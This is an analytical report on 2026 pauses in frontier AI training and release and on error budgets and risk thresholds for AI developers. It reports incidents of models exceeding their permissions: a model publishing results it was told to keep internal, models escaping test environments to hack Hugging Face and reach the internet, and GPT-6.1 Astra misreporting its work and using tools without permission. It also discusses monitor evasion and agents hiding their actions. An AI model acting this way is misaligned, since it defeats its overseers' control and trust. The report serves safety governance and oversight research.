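| Long-running model (disclosed July 20) | Unauthorized actions during internal use | OpenAI | Staff access to the model | Not disclosed | New tests and monitoring, tried out on earlier failures |
| Astra security halt (August 7) | Tests could not rule out the Critical cyber threshold | OpenAI, under its framework | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Varied, with much of it still paused on August 18 | Each piece of work meets the requirements |
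| Reinforcement learning pause (announced August 18) | The breach of Hugging Face in July | OpenAI | Training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | Better isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
| Evaluation and training halts (post of August 31) | Followed breaches of outside organizations | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear |
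| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after attacks on its own systems, and no live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (reported September 28) | Poor results in tests before release | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Public release | Permanent for this version | None, but OpenAI may train the same base model further |
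| Next flagship model (announced November 30) | A decision to require better safeguards first | Anthropic | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security by January |

### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring, it did things that earlier tests had not revealed. It was once told to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

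OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because a series of acceptable steps can produce an unacceptable result. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

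This pause was a reaction to an incident. But the limited internal release worked much like a canary release, exposing a serious weakness while few people were using the model and the harm was slight. The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because safeguards designed around particular failures should do well on those failures.

The July breach did more damage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested for hacking ability, so a gate on public release did not apply. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which, if correct, means the models were more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands.

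According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted them one at a time as they met new controls. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the training environments and extend monitoring. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

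One of OpenAI's new rules resembles Toyota's line-stop cord. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

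Anthropic's halts in August, which it described in a post on August 31, were also reactive. They followed the company's disclosure in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations.

The September pause is harder to classify. A research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, gained limited internet access and used it to query a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to September 20. It was much smaller than the July breach, yet OpenAI stopped training and internal use of all its most capable models because of what the model might have done with the access. The incident would have used very little of an error budget, so the pause is the closest any of these companies has come to a release freeze triggered by a near miss, although a safeguard still had to fail first.

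### Pauses before a loss

The Astra halt is the clearest case of a gate closing because of a measurement. OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold for cyberattacks long before Astra existed. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given new test results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the July breach.

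That breach may still have affected the response. OpenAI cited it alongside the test results as a reason for slowing down, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to such strict measures. The halt was also partial, since work that met the requirements continued.

If some work on Astra fell short of the requirements on August 7, staff had been doing that work with a model that might already have had the ability. Any developer that tests only at intervals faces this problem. If it tests a model every four weeks during training, and the model may reach a threshold at any point in between, the model will spend two weeks on average, and four at worst, in a hazard state that nobody has noticed. More frequent tests shorten this period, and applying the stricter controls before a threshold seems close would remove it.

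By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's reasons for releasing it anyway, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

Some of the evidence concerns misuse. In tests that used tricks to get harmful help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be:

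1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

OpenAI therefore relies on further layers, including automated classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and the refusal rate does not cover these.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, without a malicious user prompting them. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. The difference is too large to be chance unless there were very few tests. It is less certain how far the difference carries over to real use, because models can often recognize a test.

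Weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools without permission when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with the September pause.

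This action came before any loss and was based on tests of what the model tends to do, which the capability thresholds do not measure. OpenAI has not published a pass mark for these tests. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is a sensible way to catch a decline but would let through a model that is equally bad.

The case is also limited evidence about safety, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back: customers dislike a model that misleads them about its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that was pleasant to use but helped a few people plan attacks would be a much harder test of the gate, because most customers would never notice the problem.

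Anthropic acted at the earliest stage, before pretraining began. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and was moving engineers from new abilities to safeguards. Smaller research projects continued.

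Anthropic based this delay on whether its safeguards were ready for the model it expected to build. A capability threshold could not have triggered the delay, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. This is the most proactive of the seven cases in its timing. But Anthropic decided both when to stop and what would count as enough progress, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a decision to restart was well founded or merely impatient.

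### Restarting, and who checks

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, after attacking its own training environments to find weaknesses and strengthening them. The next model escaped 23 days later. As with Cloudflare's two outages, the second failure came before OpenAI had finished finding and closing the gaps.

OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which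 does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI also cut its most advanced training off from the live internet. This is probably the more dependable change, because it does not depend on engineers having found every flaw. IT之家 adds that a new central control can halt a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This greatly reduces the time a model has to do damage after someone notices a problem, but it does not help people detect problems.

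Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they said on October 22 that they had not verified the repairs.

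In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations more access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and the others will examine its training, tests and the workings of its models. OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary accord it signed at the White House.

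The arrangement gives assessors real evidence, but less independence than OpenAI promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of this. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a training run.

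It is also unclear how many incidents led to no pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, and many of the incidents may have been trivial. Still, there were only a handful of pauses compared with dozens of incidents, which suggests that OpenAI paused only for the incidents it considered most serious. It has not published a rule for deciding which incidents are the most serious.

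### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI proposed a gate that would apply before and during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

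The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the practices OpenAI would expect such a case to cover, each of which addresses a way training could go wrong.

| Proposed practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check training tasks for loopholes, and penalize models that exploit them | A model earns rewards by cheating and learns to cheat more |
| Track how often a model recognizes tests, with set levels that block progress | Good test results say little about behavior in real use |
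| Keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning | A model learns to write reasoning that looks harmless |
| Use partly trained models to attack the training environment | A later model finds the same way out |
| Store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them | Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident |
| Monitor runs live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | Harm spreads before anyone reacts |

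The second practice is the most interesting for a proactive mechanism. A model harms nobody by recognizing a test, so blocking progress when recognition reaches a preset level would act directly on a hazard before it causes harm. Because the pause is automatic, nobody has to make a new decision under pressure. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers.

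Safety engineering specialists had already criticized how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that AI researchers justify the method by its record in other industries but leave out much of what made it work there. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Under most AI proposals, developers instead write the argument once they have a finished model and want to release it.

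Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are one step in showing this. A developer that tests a finished model and finds no problem has not shown that the model is safe. The field uses the term "paper safety" for a poorly done safety case that people use to justify a decision somebody has already made.

They also object to a published example that goes directly from test evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They criticize researchers for dividing the case into parts, such as a separate one for pretraining, because early choices affect later dangers. They think a company's safety culture matters more as systems become harder to understand, and disagree with a suggestion that it matters mainly for less capable systems.

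OpenAI's proposal meets some of this criticism. It moves the argument earlier, from release to training, and includes choices about how to train the model as well as tests of the result. But it applies only to reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues warn against that kind of division. The Hugging Face breach happened while models were being evaluated, which a case limited to training might not have covered.

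By November OpenAI had begun to define protections for the other stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* specifies isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse at public release. IT之家 reports that the company was also introducing a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and that it expected the process to slow its releases.

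Apollo's assignment shows what the core of such a case might look like. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has not tried to do so during internal use.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

If a model had learned to conceal its reasoning, the fourth claim would be false, and the evidence for the second and third would be much weaker. A reviewer should therefore spend the most effort on the fourth. An organization other than OpenAI will assess the claims, which helps because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed.

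Both companies have since proposed wider requirements. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI would base these levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests.

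A developer can track perplexity from the start of pretraining, long before it can test for dangerous abilities, so perplexity could give early warning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at breaking into computers while hardly changing its perplexity, so a gate based on perplexity alone would let the model through.

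## What an error budget for an AI developer could contain

OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case which incidents in 2026 called for a pause. An error budget would replace some of those judgments with a rule. But a single count cannot cover all of a developer's failures, which range from leaving a request unanswered to helping with a biological attack.

The table sorts these harms by whether a developer could count them soon enough to act. The sorting is a sketch made for this report, and the delays are rough judgments.

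| Harm | Indicator | Sensor | Delay before staff see it | Can staff undo it? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages and errors | Share of requests that succeed | Server logs | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Ordinary error budget |
| Frequent minor misbehavior, such as flattering users | Share of sampled answers that break a written policy | Automated filters, human graders, complaints | Hours to weeks | Mostly, but a correction may take weeks | Error budget weighted by severity |
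| Unauthorized actions by agents, and other near misses | Unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks | Monitors that read agents' records | Minutes to months, or never if an agent hides them | Sometimes: they can restore a deleted file but not recall leaked records | Small weighted error budget, and an investigation of every serious case |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Estimated probability of severe harm | Tests of dangerous abilities, expert estimates | Possibly not until the harm occurs | No | Limit on estimated risk, and release gates |

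Google's rules for websites would work for the top row with little change. Researchers have published proposals for parts of the middle rows. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which covers AI agents inside companies, counts invented actions, policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside an agent's permitted scope against one error budget. While plenty of budget remains, the company lets agents do more by themselves. As the budget runs down, people review more of the agents' work, and when the budget runs out, the company stops giving agents more autonomy.

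Withdrawing an agent's permissions suits AI better than a release freeze does. A freeze keeps the next model from customers but leaves the faulty one running, whereas a company can quickly stop an agent from making payments.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that operate networks and software services, describes a stricter version in which an agent may take each action only if the service's remaining error budget would stay above a set minimum. This protects the service from outages that agents cause, but it would not stop an agent from leaking data.

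### Misbehavior without a fixed boundary

A developer must define misbehavior before counting it, and for chat models the definition keeps changing. In Google's podcast *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Tiengo Ferreira of the Gemini safety team compares his work with his earlier job in search ranking, where the rules about what to show were fairly settled. He finds chat model safety "squishy" and sees it as a continuum, because people can ask a model anything. He is unsure whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem. What counts as misbehavior also depends on the customer, since a hospital needs detailed answers about medical procedures that a children's game should not give.

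Suppose graders find 400 bad answers in a sample of 100,000. The developer then adds flattery to its definition of a bad answer, and the graders find 900 in the same sample. The budget now looks overspent, although the model has not changed. The developer could correct for this by grading one sample under both definitions and adjusting the budget by the difference. Somebody outside the product team should approve each new definition, because narrowing the definition frees up budget just as loosening an SLO does.

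The sensors are weak too. Barnes, a product manager who works on model safety, says that ratings from users and posts on social media show only a small part of what people experience. Conversations can be very long, and their context may stretch over several sessions. He recommends watching how often automatic filters block an answer and checking samples by hand, to find out how many bad answers a filter catches (its true positive rate) and how many good ones it blocks (its false positive rate). If the share it blocks jumps from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed. With both rates, a developer can estimate how many answers are bad:

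share of bad answers = (share blocked − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the filter catches 90% of bad answers and also blocks 4% of good ones. If it blocks 5% of all answers, about 1.2% of answers are bad. If it blocks 10%, about 7% are bad, six times as many. But the block rate would also rise from 5% to 10% if the model behaved as before and the filter began to block 9% of good answers. The developer has to grade a fresh sample of answers to find out which has happened.

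### How long a correction takes

Restoring the previous version, the usual quick remedy for a website, may not help with a model, because that version may have the same flaw and because deploying a model takes hours or days. Google's two guests describe several kinds of correction:

| Correction | Time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact wording of a harmful request | Minutes | Fails when someone rephrases the request |
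| Change the model's written instructions or its filters | Short, since staff can update them while the service runs | The model may ignore instructions, and people can trick filters |
| Train the model on one narrow problem | A couple of hours, and a couple more to deploy | Google has not published its methods |
| Add a small round of general training | Weeks, mostly to design the steps and prepare the data | Too slow for an urgent problem |

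If users discover a trick that produces 50 harmful answers an hour, a budget of 1,000 a month lasts 20 hours. Narrow training that takes four hours would limit the total to 200, while a three-week correction would allow 25,200. Even at a burn rate of 2, a four-week budget lasts only two weeks, so a three-week correction would come too late even if work started on the first day. The developer would need a stopgap, such as a crude filter or switching off the affected feature.

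Tiengo Ferreira adds that a repair can cause a new problem that needs its own repair. Repairs should therefore pass through a release gate like any other change, though this makes them even slower.

### Counting unauthorized actions

Consider a hypothetical developer whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a month. It permits one unauthorized action per 100,000 tasks, which gives a budget of 100 a month. In one month its monitoring finds 45. Monitoring misses some, so:

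estimated true number = number found / catch rate

| Share of unauthorized actions that monitoring catches | Estimated true number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | Continue |
| 60% | 75 | Continue |
| 45% | 100 | The budget is exactly used up |
| 40% | 112 | Stop |
| 20% | 225 | Stop |

The same 45 reports can justify either decision, depending on the monitor's catch rate. Staff can estimate that rate by planting violations and counting how many the monitor catches. If they plant 20 and it catches 12, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The true number of unauthorized actions could therefore be between 58 and 116, so the developer cannot tell whether it has exceeded its budget. If they plant 50 and it catches 30, the range narrows to between 62 and 97, just within the budget.

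These ranges are still too optimistic. They leave out chance variation in which real violations the monitor catches, and staff may plant violations that are easier to spot than real ones. An agent that deliberately hides its actions could lower the catch rate for the cases that matter most.

If the developer charged only the violations it found against the budget, a worse monitor would make the budget look healthier. Of 75 real violations, a monitor with a 60% catch rate finds 45, and one with a 30% rate finds about 22. The developer could remove the incentive to monitor poorly by charging the high end of the estimated range. A team that had planted only 20 violations would then be charged 116 and have to stop, while one that had planted 50 would be charged 97 and could continue.

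Published indicators do not solve this problem. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a policy violation rate and a human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor steps in. Fewer interventions could mean that the agents behave better or that the supervisors have stopped paying attention.

The count also has to reflect how serious each action is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures severity separately from accuracy, because two agents that both complete 80% of their tasks may do very different amounts of damage in the other 20%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a weighted budget in which critical failures count as 3, high-severity ones as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0.5. A customer service chatbot could have a budget of 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, while a system for credit decisions should have a separate one.

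These weights seem much too close together for agents. A critical failure counts as much as six low ones, so an agent that deleted a customer's database would use no more of the budget than one that looked into six files outside its folder. Suppose the developer in the example used weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead. A month with 75 low violations would use 75 points, and work would continue. If one of the 75 were critical, the total would be 1,074, more than ten times the budget. The developer would also need a catch rate for each level, since a monitor probably catches a deleted database more often than a file read outside the agent's folder.

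Near misses should be weighted by what could have happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline's AI agent that must check each caller's identity before opening their account. A caller gives a booking reference without being asked, and the agent skips the check. No harm results because the caller is the real account holder, but an impostor who guessed a reference could gain access the same way.

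### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

For catastrophes there may be no events to count, and by the rule of three a clean record proves little. A developer can limit the estimated risk instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. It combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, whereas capability thresholds usually leave out the likelihood. A developer might decide, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

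Thresholds can leave a middle range between what is allowed and what is forbidden. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In between, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Setting risk limits for AI is hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain Swiss installations and tunnels. A developer that copied another industry's limit could therefore choose between limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000. It would also have to weigh the benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries, which its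 revenue may not reflect.

An error budget could also measure risk against a fixed baseline, which would prevent small increases from accumulating across releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers assess only the risk that a model adds, and that they measure it against different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. Such baselines can move as new models are released. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can pass while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

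Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI models fail. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. Setting a threshold beforehand stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as JPMorgan's analysts did with their new value-at-risk model.

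One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert controls the total estimate. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set their capability thresholds, which are easier to test. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to bring in outside testers or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. Someone would then have to examine the decision, even if the estimate was too uncertain to settle it automatically.

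The 2026 literature suggests this caution is still justified. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes help with biological weapons, have no numerical definition that anyone could enforce consistently. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can give a false sense of precision and hide the many ways harm could occur. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin below each threshold, and that developers often leave this margin out. For example, if the limit were 1 in 10,000 and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer would have to act at an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

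Loss of control is the hardest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to decide how likely a model must be to undermine human control before safeguards should be mandatory, and to detect when a model has reached that point. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to combine separate warning signs into one measure. It compares 13 frontier models and finds systematic differences in risk that capability alone does not explain. This is a good reason to measure how models behave as well as what they can do. But comparing models does not show how probable a catastrophe is, and there are no past cases of lasting loss of control to check the scores against.

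Multiplying probability by severity also fails if the severity is unlimited. As Feakins and colleagues point out, the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, so a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a catastrophe is rated as risky as one with a 10% chance. A developer can avoid this by limiting the probability directly.

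### Quantitative risk models

SaferAI, the organization that scored developers' safety frameworks, has developed one of the most detailed methods for producing such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose specific scenarios and estimate the harm without AI. They then estimate how each part of the scenario changes as models score higher on standard tests. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

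expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 25 and the success rate to 7%, the damage rises to $105 million. The total more than doubles even though no factor rises by more than 40%, so a test of a single ability would miss the combined increase.

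*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It splits each attack into steps and multiplies together the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence for each factor, then discussed the results and estimated again. A single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also made estimates, playing five experts with different backgrounds.

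In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the estimated risk. The size of the increase was much less certain. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For total risk, the human experts' increases were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

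A disagreement of that size could easily decide whether a model passes. If the limit were $1 billion a year, one group might estimate $2 billion and the other $200 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which factor they disagree about, which is harder in a report that describes a risk only as "significant". The results also date from October 2025, well before OpenAI's Astra.

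*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) tries to put different developers' cyber thresholds on one scale by translating them into expected yearly harm. It points out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold, which describes an ability, without reaching Google DeepMind's, which describes added harm. It also multiplies the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, restricted access as less, and published weights can count as more. If restricted access had a factor of 0.2, a model that would add $2 billion of harm a year with public access would add $400 million. A developer could then stay within its limit by restricting access, without changing the model.

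However, the evidence for these release factors is the weakest part of the calculation. Even the baseline is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that global cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The researchers describe their other values as illustrative and say the result does not determine whether to release a model. They consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

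### Dividing a risk budget

A risk threshold becomes a risk budget when several models or teams share one limit and the developer has to divide it between them. How the developer divides it can change what is permitted. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The government then replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90 in a million. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million would have passed the new rule but failed the old one, even though its total risk was below the old total.

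*CENTRY* (2026) proposes that an organization first check whether the intended use of an AI system is permitted. The system then gets a total risk budget, the sum of separate budgets for its data, hardware and models. Adding the budgets assumes that each part contributes its own share of the risk. But a model that can write malware and a server with open internet access may each be fairly harmless alone and dangerous together, and it is unclear which budget should include the risk of the combination.

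Adding up probabilities is safe in one respect. The chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

If ten teams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 1 in 1,000, even if their failures share a cause. This rule, called the union bound, works only if each team's figure includes accidents it would cause jointly with other teams.

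Limits on the size of a loss are harder to add. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million. Each agent's value at risk at the 95% level is zero, because it has a 96% chance of losing nothing. But the chance that at least one of them loses $1 million is 7.8%, so the pair's value at risk is $1 million, although the separate figures add up to zero.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) avoids this by dividing the permitted probability between the agents. If the pair may exceed its limit 5% of the time, each agent could get 2.5%. At that stricter level, each agent's value at risk is $1 million, and the sum of $2 million is enough to cover the pair. The paper proves that its method comes close to the best possible answer when the losses are independent.

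Agents that follow the same signal may act together, so limits on each agent may not keep a company's total exposure within what it can tolerate. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate. With ten agents, exposure stayed within the $250,000, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times that amount. Every order was within its agent's limit, so a count of unauthorized actions would have stayed at zero.

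They propose that software outside the agents' control keep one account for the whole group. Before each purchase, the software reserves the amount the company probably could not get back, which was 52% of the price in the simulation, and refuses the purchase if too little budget remains. This kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs, but it let through only 14% of the purchases the agents attempted during the rush. With a circuit breaker that stopped the agents only after losses reached the limit, losses grew to 2.2 times the limit when reports arrived late.

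Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that even this account can fail if a shared cause makes many losses worse at once, because it adds up charges calculated as if the losses were independent. Their example is also unusually easy to quantify. Nobody can say with similar confidence how much of a budget an agent should use up by copying a confidential file.

Teams will also have different needs. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) plans routes for groups of moving agents. It divides the allowed risk equally or gives more to agents with riskier routes, then transfers unused allowance to agents that cannot find a route without it, in one version through a kind of market. A developer could do the same with its teams, but a team could exaggerate its risk to get a larger share and later underestimate what it had used. Transfers would also make the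 company more likely to use its whole budget.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly assess one risk at a time and either omit the total risk or leave it implicit. In some industries, a company may accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk equally elsewhere. Such trade-offs are reasonable between two sources of the same harm, such as two agents that might each leak customer data. An AI developer should not allow them between the rows of the table at the start of this section, because it could then accept a higher chance of a biological attack after a month without outages.

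## Whether a budget would hold under competition

The risk of losing customers discourages a website's operator from setting its reliability target too low, but most of the harm from an AI-assisted attack or a loss of control would fall on people who never chose to use the model. A developer that keeps to a budget for such harm gives up revenue mainly for other people's benefit, while its rivals continue as before.

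### Who pays for a catastrophe

A hypothetical developer has used up its budget. A freeze would cost it $500 million and remove a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The developer would pay for at most $20 billion of that harm, because paying that much would bankrupt it.

| | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected saving from a freeze | Cost of the freeze | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
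| Developer | $20 billion | $200 million | $500 million | Loses $300 million |
| Society | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $500 million at most | Gains at least $9.5 billion |

The developer does not freeze, although freezing is worth at least 20 times what it costs. It would freeze out of self-interest only if it stood to lose $50 billion or more. Nuclear power has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance it can obtain. The cap limits what operators pay, but it does not reduce the harm an accident does.

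The $20 billion may look low for a company like Anthropic, which the stock market values at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A fall of about 4% in its share price would cost its shareholders $50 billion. A company that expected a catastrophe to ruin it would therefore have good reason to freeze, whatever the courts could make it pay. It would have less reason if nobody could trace the attack to its model, or if its managers thought a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway.

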